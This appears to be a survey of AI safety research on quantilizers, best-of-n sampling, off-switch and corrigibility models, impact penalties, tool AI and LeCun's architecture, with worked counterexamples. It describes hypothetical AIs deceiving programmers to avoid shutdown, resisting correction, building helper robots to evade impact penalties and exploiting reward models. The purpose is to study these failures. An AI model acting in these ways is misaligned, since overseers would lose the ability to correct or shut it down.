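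*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that many ways of making decisions lead to power-seeking for most goals, including quantilizers whose base distribution treats every available outcome as equally likely. Such a distribution is easy to write down, but nobody has a reason to trust it. If most of the outcomes open to an AI involve gaining power, an AI that picks at random from the best ones will usually gain power.

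### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

In practice, developers would probably use a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may be unsafe even if the people it imitates are safe. Russell, whose warning helped motivate the quantilizer, is a co-author.

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT with a close relative of quantilization. The AI maximises its reward while keeping its KL divergence from a base model small. KL divergence is the average, over the actions the AI takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI is to take an action than the base model is. A quantilizer's KL divergence is never more than $\log(1/q)$, but a limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than quantilization does, because it only limits an average. For example,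 an AI can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to 10 per cent with a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A quantilizer with the same divergence could raise it to no more than about three in a million.

The main argument applies to quantilizers too. A careful imitator that has never seen people in some new situation has to give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen and colleagues modelled an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe people's behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One such program says that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then start doing whatever maximises the AI's reward. It fits all the data so far as well as the true program does. If it is 20 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the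 true program's weight.

A realistic theory of this kind would need many more bits. But more data about people barely helps, because the theory can always refer to some simple event that hasn't happened yet. The quantilizer's bound still holds relative to the imitator, so if the imitator gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something no person would do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 1 per cent of the time.

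To look for signs of this in a real model, they trained an AI to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the base model. The AI earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the AI learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. The AI used most of the budget at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, and staying silent used almost none of the budget.

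With a budget of 10 nats, the AI did this less consistently. That budget corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who is talking. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat AI's 85 per cent of the time. Silence isn't a catastrophe, and the researchers say the systems were too weak to test the theory directly. But the experiment shows an AI using a fairly small budget to reach behaviour that is much more probable under its base model than people would judge it to be.

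In the proposed remedy, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among these, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to do something, so a bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability, like the agents that ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its chance of asking falls toward zero over time. In 2024 nobody knew how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, at a useful scale.

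### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, a simple method used with language models, comes close to quantilizing. Developers draw n answers from a model, score them and return the highest-scoring one. The method can return a particular answer only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's base probability. So best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

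If a harmful answer with the highest possible score has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single draw, the chance that best-of-n returns it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

This probability is about one in 10,000 with 100 draws, as in the earlier example, and 63 per cent with a million. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same general point, that best-of-n can return only what the base model could have produced, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and on the number of draws.

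A quantilizer treats everything in its top fraction alike, whereas best-of-n always takes the highest score it has seen, so it comes closest to the full factor of n for the highest scores, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. Developers can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing many more samples and choosing at random among the best 1 per cent. Both methods need a lot of computation when q is tiny, because finding a one-in-a-billion answer takes about a billion draws. The AI could instead search for good answers directly, but it isn't clear how to train a search that stays within the cap.

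Research from 2026 deals with the same trade-off, mostly without removing it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-n is open to reward hacking when the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers, and subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unusual. This works if the penalty is large for answers that fool the scorer and small for good ones, which is itself an assumption. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) notes that an AI can stay close to its reference distribution by not optimising at all, and derives a bound on how much usefulness a developer gives up by staying close.

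*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound similar to Taylor's on how much developers lose by training on an imperfect reward instead of the true one. Apart from a constant that depends on how strongly the training optimises, the bound is the product of two numbers. One measures how much the reward's error varies over a chosen distribution of examples. The other is the largest factor by which training can make any output more likely than it is in that distribution, and it corresponds to 1/q in Taylor's bound. Developers can therefore accept a larger factor if they have made the reward more accurate on examples from that distribution. Taylor's bound assumes nothing about the score, so improving the score does not tighten the bound.

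### Agreement about the theorem, but not about its use

None of these critics disputes Taylor's theorem, but they disagree about whether its assumptions can hold for work that matters. By the standards used here, the disagreement about quantilizers has shifted, much as the dispute about debate did when the later theorem moved it to whether real arguments are stable.

No one is on record as changing their view of the wider problem because of the theorem. MIRI said from the start that the method was not a magic bullet. After the quantilizer paper, Taylor et al., including Yudkowsky, still listed designing systems that try "as hard as necessary but no harder" as an open problem. Carey, in *When to use quantilization*, called the idea "one of the best innovations in AI safety so far" but said the field had given it little attention. He thought this was partly because researchers were unclear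 about which problem it formally solves.

Others have been dismissive in online discussions. One critic argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must describe its plan in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or about seven bits when q is 0.01. He considered the idea a failure because MIRI's researchers had already looked at restricting what an AI can output and weren't satisfied with it. Another called it a dead end because an AI can take a goal much too far without pursuing it to the extreme. A more favourable reader thought quantilizing was safe as long as the result resembled a slightly lucky person, and dangerous if developers pushed it much further.

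These people could all accept the same proof because they disagree about how small q would have to be. Someone who expects a good human plan with a little luck to be enough can set q to 0.01 and get a meaningful guarantee. Yudkowsky thinks preventing a catastrophe will take a system that searches far beyond what people would come up with. Such a system would need a q so small that the bound would allow almost anything, so he can accept the theorem without becoming more hopeful.

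## Off switches and side effects: formal models refuted by counterexample

Disputes about off switches have been more clear-cut than the one about quantilizers, because the formal models specify what an AI will do in each situation. If a researcher claims that an AI of a certain design will always accept shutdown, a critic can refute the claim by finding one situation in which it won't.

Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Most goals give an AI a similar reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

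### Rewarding an AI for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the problem with a three-step model. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The researchers wanted an AI that shuts down when the programmers press the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, builds only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job.

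The obvious scheme gives the AI its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the job is worth 10, the reward for shutting down is 3, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The AI's expected score is 6.5. If it can give up 1 point of its job score to deceive the programmers, so that they press the button only 10 per cent of the time, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. If the reward for shutting down is 20 instead, the AI scores higher when the programmers press the button, so it may do something harmful to make them press it.

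Armstrong had proposed a way to balance the two, called utility indifference. The AI's score for shutting down, $U_S$, gets a correction that depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a],$$

where $U_N$ is its normal score. The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and Soares and his co-authors (who included Armstrong and Yudkowsky) proved that in their version it will accept no reduction in its normal score to change the odds.

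The same proof led to two counterexamples, because it implies that the AI chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. For example, if the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

In the other counterexample, the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects to score 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the AI expects to score 10 and builds the arm.

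This resembles the shutdown exercise that Yudkowsky later described to Ngo. Writing out failures also saves other people time. Someone who read that MIRI's workshops had produced no really good idea came up with a proposal within minutes and could find no fault in it. Another researcher suggested comparing it with Armstrong's papers, and it turned out to be very similar to utility indifference.

Soares and colleagues also doubted the alternative of making the AI uncertain about its own goal. They imagined an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and programmers who plan to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would readily learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

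### Waiting for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this alternative. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure whether some action would be good. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, and the person knows which value is correct.

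| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. In their model, a button press is evidence about what the person wants, whereas Soares and colleagues had treated it as something to compensate the AI for.

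If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is less than the value of acting at once if e is above 0.4. More generally, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, will wait only if e is less than 1 − p. The person therefore has to be less likely to make a mistake than the robot thinks it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

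Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors knew about this limit and thought it was partly desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. They modelled a person whose mistakes mostly happen when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

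### A robot with a sign error

An AI can also be overconfident because its programmers made a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which this happens. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to satisfy a person's goals, which it learns by observing the person. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the person knows which. A safe action is always worth 1. In 10 per cent of games the programmers get a sign wrong, so the AI values the bad outcome at +54.

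The faulty AI believes the risky action is good in both cases, so it expects any sensible person to approve. If someone orders it to shut down, it treats the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make, and carries on. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since nobody can earn more than 2, the person would be better off not using the AI.

Carey tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and press the button when the AI does anything else, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the AI can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version will take it. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down too, so nothing gets done. A simple form of utility indifference works if the AI loses a little by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains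 even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

Other researchers at Berkeley had proposed a safeguard against faulty models. The AI obeys every order for a trial period and then checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If not, it keeps obeying. Carey gave a counterexample in which the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Its predictions look perfect, so after the trial period it stops taking orders and performs the bad action every time.

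None of this contradicts the theorem. Carey identified the assumption that fails, which is that the AI has correct beliefs about the reward, given the evidence. Developers want an off switch for cases in which they have got something like this wrong. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors, and that the AI has no incentive to remove. He thought it was quite feasible to describe such a system in the same framework. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reported some debate about whether it is desirable that these AIs treat a shutdown as evidence about what people want.

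### When the AI has nothing more to learn

In the article *updated deference*, Yudkowsky raised an objection that doesn't depend on a mistake as crude as a flipped sign. An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because they know something it doesn't. But it could learn what they know by watching them, and it would then have no reason to defer. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and pursue the goal itself.

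The blogger Scott Alexander said he struggled with this argument for a long time before explaining it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) In his example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, someone screams and lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue paperclips and is left with red paperclips and yellow staples.

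If the AI has two options, and the right one is worth 100 to it and the wrong one nothing, guessing is worth 50. Suppose people would achieve something worth 60 by the AI's standards without it. The AI should then let them switch it off rather than guess. But it would do better still to block the switch, find out which option people want, and choose that one, which is worth nearly 100. The off-switch game doesn't include this possibility, because the robot learns only from the person's one decision.

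Developers can't avoid this problem by making the AI believe that people's behaviour is no evidence about its goal. An AI that believed this would also learn nothing about its goal from people trying to switch it off, so it would have no reason to defer to them.

Alexander wrote in his post that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play such a game. Russell replied that this is true only of AI built on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero use old-fashioned search. Answering Russell, Yudkowsky granted that people can train systems that appear to pursue simple goals in a fully specified setting like a board game. But he said that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue actual paperclips in the world beyond its camera.

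Russell also thought Alexander undervalued the step from writing down human values to writing down a rule for learning them. He compared this step to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is hopeless in your head but easy with an algorithm. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values. He said this simplicity helps someone build an AI that never needs correcting, but does nothing to make a faulty one accept correction.

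On shutdown, Russell argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the AI will ask permission first if observing might do harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line. He saw no problem if observing is certain to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it will defend itself before that point.

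Alexander thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong and uncorrectable model of what people want. Russell said this could happen only if the developers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. Even then, he argued, an AI that got people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had would probably do far better than people working alone.

Alexander had written that his argument applied even to an AI whose goal differed from people's by only 0.1 per cent, but he and Russell seem to have meant different things by this. Russell was measuring the loss in the final outcome. A goal can also be nearly right because it omits only one of a thousand things people care about, and an AI that pursues it hard enough could still produce a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky believed that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead to something so far from human values that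 maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

So both sides now agreed that an AI with a fixed, wrong goal will resist shutdown, and that a good enough learning rule would lead to a good outcome. They still disagreed about whether anyone can write such a rule. In this report's terms, the disagreement had shifted, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky reported a change of view.

Not everyone else at Berkeley sided with Russell. One of his doctoral students thought the approach had a very thin margin for error and failed in exactly the cases where people most want the AI to listen. The student also said that two thirds of the people at CHAI whom another student had informally surveyed agreed more with Yudkowsky. The survey was small and unpublished, but it is some evidence because the result goes against the centre's founder.

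Shah took a position between the two. He accepted that such an AI might refuse to switch off, and thought this was fine if the learning rule was right. He compared it to loving parents, who don't kill themselves because their toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead. He thought the AI would take its time, because it would have billions of years ahead of it and could easily find it worthwhile to spend a thousand of them learning one more fact about human values. He worried about the narrow safety margin too, but wondered whether a slightly wrong model would imply that people don't mind being murdered, given all the evidence that they do.

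### Newer shutdown designs

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, works on a version of the problem that doesn't depend on the AI learning human values. In *The shutdown problem*, he proves theorems suggesting that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. He uses the theorems to decide which condition to give up, and proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather make ten paperclips than five before a shutdown at noon, but has no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight.

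An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will choose whichever option comes with a small bonus, and Carey exploited this by letting the AI gain a little from avoiding the button. But if you have no preference between two very different careers, an extra pound a year in one of them won't make you prefer it. Thornley wants his agent to lack a preference between shutdown times in this way.

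*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such an agent might not keep the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth once wrote that an agent can have such gaps without ever choosing a strategy that it considers worse than another, but Soares convinced him that this was wrong. A committee whose members each have a veto will pass up some good trades, but the members can all gain by agreeing in advance whose wishes will prevail in which cases. Similarly, an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, even by its original standards, by committing to fill them in. The essay presents this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one. If it holds, Thornley's agent would have to be unable or unwilling to make that commitment in order to keep its gaps.

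*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control and gets access to its own off switch, it will press the switch instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that an AI with a strong enough incentive to shut down might do damage so that people would switch it off. Goldstein argues that this objection is less serious than it looks.

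Russell's own group has since found a counterexample by weakening one assumption of the original game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, no longer assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Suppose the AI has seen test results showing that an action is worth +10, but can't show them to the person, and the action looks harmful without them. A perfectly rational person will press the switch. This affects the AI in the same way as a mistake by the person would, so it does better by not waiting. The paper shows that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. This matters because the most worrying AI systems would know a great deal that people don't.

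Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and hidden information. The AI has five separate utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the others. Carey's AI failed because a single wrong sign corrupted all its goals, whereas here an error in the task reward can't outweigh deference. But developers would still have to specify the other four functions correctly and get a trained AI to act on them.

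### A penalty on side effects

To limit the AI's impact, Nayebi uses a version of attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Alex Turner devised as a doctoral student. Turner started from the observation that a bomb matters because it changes what people are able to do, and nobody would count it as a disaster if it went off in an empty desert. He therefore penalised an AI for changing what it would be able to achieve, so that developers wouldn't have to list the side effects they wanted to avoid. One version of the formula is

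$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\left|Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$ is how well the AI would do at some unrelated, even randomly chosen, goal if it took $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

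Suppose a robot must cross a room, and the quickest way is to push a crate into a corner from which no one can retrieve it. The unrelated goal is to have the crate against the far wall. The robot could achieve 0.8 of this goal if it did nothing now, and 0 if it pushed the crate into the corner, so the penalty for pushing it is $\lambda$. If the robot stepped around the crate instead, it could still achieve 0.76, so the penalty would be only $0.05\lambda$.

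This worked surprisingly well in tests. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that the AI behaved cautiously in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. In the larger environments, the AI's task was to destroy red cells, and it learned to leave fragile green patterns alone although nobody had penalised it for touching them.

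### The robot that builds a helper

Armstrong found a way around the penalty and described it in *Appendix*. In the example, a robot's task is to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain squares that give any robot the permanent ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The unrelated goal is to stand on a red button reachable only by teleporting, so the penalty measures how close the robot is to gaining that power. At first the method succeeds, because the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

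Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot from nearby materials. While it builds, it stays two moves from a teleporter, so its measured power doesn't change. Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing forever. Its penalty is then zero, because the formula compares its action with doing nothing. The helper walks to a teleporter, becomes powerful and presses the blue button. The plan is worthwhile whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

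The penalty fails because it measures what the first robot could do if it switched to the unrelated goal. The first robot can program the helper to interfere in that case, just enough to keep the measured power constant, and to act freely otherwise. Developers might try to count the helper's abilities as the first robot's own, but they would then have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong pointed out that a boulder the robot sets rolling could serve the same purpose.

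He also worked out which variants of the penalty still work. Developers can instead compare the world with one where the AI had never acted, so that standing still no longer cancels the penalty. A helper still lets the robot avoid most of the penalty for gaining power, but not the penalty for losing power. For example, a robot that has to give the helper its only pair of legs is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button itself.

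Turner welcomed the counterexample and called it the main open challenge in measuring impact. In February 2020 he proposed a revised formula that replaces the unrelated goal with the AI's own. Any gain in the AI's ability to achieve its own goal would show up in this measure, so he thought the change should rule out tricks like Armstrong's.

Armstrong answered with a helper whose instructions depend on when the first robot finishes building it. If the robot finishes on time, the helper holds the robot back for one turn before pursuing the goal. If the robot pauses for a turn, the helper starts on the goal as soon as it is ready. The goal is achieved equally soon either way, so the penalty is the same for building as for doing nothing. Armstrong argued that an AI can defeat the penalty whenever it can restrict its own future actions, and that a helper is just a clear example. Turner added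 the objection to his own post and basically agreed with it. He still thought it was probably a fixable flaw in the design, because earlier objections had turned out that way.

In 2022 Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning human-level AI and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Another researcher who had worked on them replied that they were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion. This is a rare case of an inventor publicly giving up on a design, but Armstrong's helper was not the reason Turner gave. He said he had become hopeful about a different theory, of how people come to have their values, and noticed he no longer had much hope for older approaches, though the new theory gave him no specific objection to them. In 2024 he added that AI had developed differently than he had expected. A robot running on a language model is unlikely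 to infer that its owner wants vases broken for the sake of a clean floor.

### Why Turner and Armstrong came closer to agreement

Turner and Armstrong agreed about whether the formula works, while Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether uncertainty makes an AI safe. I think the difference is mostly due to what each counterexample assumes. Armstrong's works if the AI can build a helper or restrict itself, and nobody who worries about very capable AI doubts that it could. Yudkowsky's works only if developers give the AI initial beliefs that lead it to the wrong goal, so Russell could accept all of the reasoning and reply that developers should choose better beliefs.

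Turner also had less to defend. He had claimed that a particular formula would prevent power-seeking, and he could check each trick against it line by line. Russell was defending a research programme, which can continue after a model fails because researchers can change the model, as Garber and colleagues did. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues note that researchers had explored this kind of game only in simple settings, and they have begun to scale it up.

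Even Turner and Armstrong agree only about specific formulas, not about every possible penalty on impact. In 2020 Turner gave a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Each counterexample refutes only the designs to which it applies, so showing that no such formula exists would require a proof that covers every formula.

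## Blueprints for whole AI systems and the parts left undefined

Blueprints for whole AI systems name the parts and show how they fit together, but don't explain how to build each one. This makes them harder to refute than a formula for avoiding side effects, which is specific enough that one counterexample can refute it. Blueprints still help critics, who can point to a part and ask how to build it.

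### An AI that works like Google Maps

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to form a view of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and discussed it by phone and email with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. They edited the record together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened.

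Karnofsky thought developers could build an AI that reports instead of acting. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that any powerful optimiser would be hard to make safe. Karnofsky had heard this argument repeatedly from people close to the institute, and it had never made sense to him for a system that doesn't rewrite its own code or collect its own data. So he wrote out the program he had in mind. In outline, it was:

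```
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    predict its outcome from a fixed set of data
    score the outcome against the goal
report the best action, with its predicted effects
```

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. A week later, Tallinn named the prediction function. His follow-up questions were mostly about how easily people could turn the predictor into something else, for example by adding a loop that keeps asking it for the best action and carries out the answers. He had already imagined a program that repeatedly asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

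Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was probably easy. He agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried about greedy or malicious users, and thought the institute's research on giving AI good goals would not help with them. They also disagreed about whether the system could improve itself. Tallinn thought the obvious next step would be to ask it for better source code. Karnofsky answered that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, so even a very intelligent system might not find a better method quickly. The pseudocode narrowed the disagreement, since both men now thought the tool was dangerous and knew which part they were arguing about.

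In 2012 Karnofsky made the argument public, as one of his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He called four components of the pseudocode "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they work. These components have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without trying every action, and explain the plan to the user.

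No real system could run the loop over every possible action, although that line of the program looks harmless. A Rubik's Cube allows 18 moves at each turn, so there are about $10^{25}$ sequences of 20 moves, and the real world offers far more options. A real system has to take shortcuts, so the plan it reports will depend on how it searches as well as on how it scores outcomes. Yudkowsky pointed out that people needed 15 years to prove that some position of the cube takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that beat people at problems like this would need to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much less like a route finder.

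The last line of the pseudocode also leaves a lot undefined. If the AI reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check. Developers could reward the AI for plans that people understand, but the AI would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that the patient will certainly die of it soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This outcome satisfies the request, because the disease is gone and the patient spent nothing on a cure.

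Yudkowsky offered to examine any other specification the same way. He would ask its inventor to make the vague parts precise, and then show "a neutral judge how that math would go wrong". He wanted a neutral judge because inventors usually told him that he had described something they didn't mean. He named one exception, Marcus Hutter, who had defined an ideal agent called AIXI in exact mathematical terms. By Yudkowsky's account, after some discussion with people from the institute, Hutter came to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize its own reward button.

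Karnofsky then based a second version of his tool on AIXI, which considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. His program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

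AIXI's equation allowed Yudkowsky to make a more definite objection. The equation scores only what comes in through the agent's sensors. The agent's predictions come from a vast mixture of programs, one of which may model the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise, so developers have no fixed representation of the outside world in which to define a goal. Yudkowsky said nobody could yet specify such an agent even for a goal as simple as making gliders, small moving patterns in the Game of Life, without telling it in advance how its world was built.

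Asking the AI about a policy's effects raises a similar problem. Someone who wants more computer storage needs to know that the plan will overwrite everyone's music collection, but doesn't need to know about the thousands of other changes it will make. The AI can pick out the important effects only if it already knows what people care about.

Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and didn't consider it a promising route to AI. He thought software developers had repeatedly overcome both difficulties by building things, testing them and improving the interface, as with Google Maps, and he saw no reason why this would stop working. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. The exchange ended there without agreement, but the dispute had shifted from whether a tool would be safe to whether ordinary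 software development could produce its parts.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described moving from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for ignoring the institute's concerns, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. Then he watched researchers respond to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and saw none of them use this argument.

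A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Karnofsky had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. It now seemed to him that agents might be much easier to build than tools, and that it would be extremely hard to see how such systems reach their answers.

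Yudkowsky had warned about the second of these in 2012, when he told Karnofsky that people can't understand most AI algorithms. So his questions had led to the right component. But Karnofsky does not list the reply among his reasons. He writes that he had already recognised both possibilities but felt they were unlikely until he saw where the field was going. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

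After language models arrived, one reader looked back on the exchange and thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the models were far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but hardly acted as agents. Developers have since turned the same kind of model into agents such as Claude Code, largely by running it in a loop and carrying out its answers, a step Tallinn had expected to be easy.

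### What goes into the cost module

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published an architecture for AI that can learn and plan as people do. It runs a loop much like Karnofsky's. An actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts what will happen, and a cost module calculates how bad the result would be. The AI then carries out the lowest-cost plan instead of reporting it.

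The cost module has two parts. Developers build in the first, the intrinsic cost, which plays the role of innate drives in people and doesn't change with learning. The second, the critic, learns to predict the AI's future intrinsic cost. LeCun argued that an AI built this way could be steered and controlled, and could even be kind and empathetic.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI that resembles the brain, asked in 2023 what code would go into the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design. LeCun had suggested hunger, pain and curiosity, along with drives toward good behaviour that he described in only a few sentence fragments. Byrnes argued that each of the first three would give the AI a reason to resist shutdown, as most goals do. Developers can't leave out all three, because the AI may need curiosity to learn.

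LeCun had said so little about how kindness would work that Byrnes had to invent a design for it to criticise. In this design, people watch video from a robot's cameras and rate how happy the humans look. The developers train a neural network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and put it inside the cost module. The robot might then incur a very low cost by keeping people strapped to their beds on a morphine drip, where they deliriously thank it. It might also discover that films of happy people score well, start making its own, and find that certain strange textures score higher than any real person.

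Both examples take the network far from the frames that people rated. The critic has a similar problem when it judges plans unlike any the AI has tried. Byrnes thought the resulting errors were especially dangerous because the AI, like any maximiser, would tend to seek them out. Even if the network were always right, nobody could be sure that the AI's kind drives would outweigh its selfish ones.

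A commenter thought Byrnes had got a detail wrong, because LeCun's cost module takes the world model's internal features as input, not raw video. Byrnes said this had occurred to him, but he didn't understand how it could work. The intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed, while the features keep changing as the AI learns. The diagram also didn't explain how a fixed module could keep using features whose meaning might change.

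*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's objections. It also argues that the design is worth studying even for people who never expect to use it, because they will need practice at finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI.

LeCun does not seem to have answered the critique in public. In June 2023, soon after it appeared, he argued in a debate against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI poses no existential threat, partly because people will solve the safety problem. Byrnes thought the biggest reason he and LeCun disagreed was that LeCun believed he already knew, in outline, how to make a subservient AI with human-level abilities. Byrnes expected that if LeCun gave up that belief, he would also give up many of his other arguments, such as the claim that good people's AIs will stop bad people's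 AIs.

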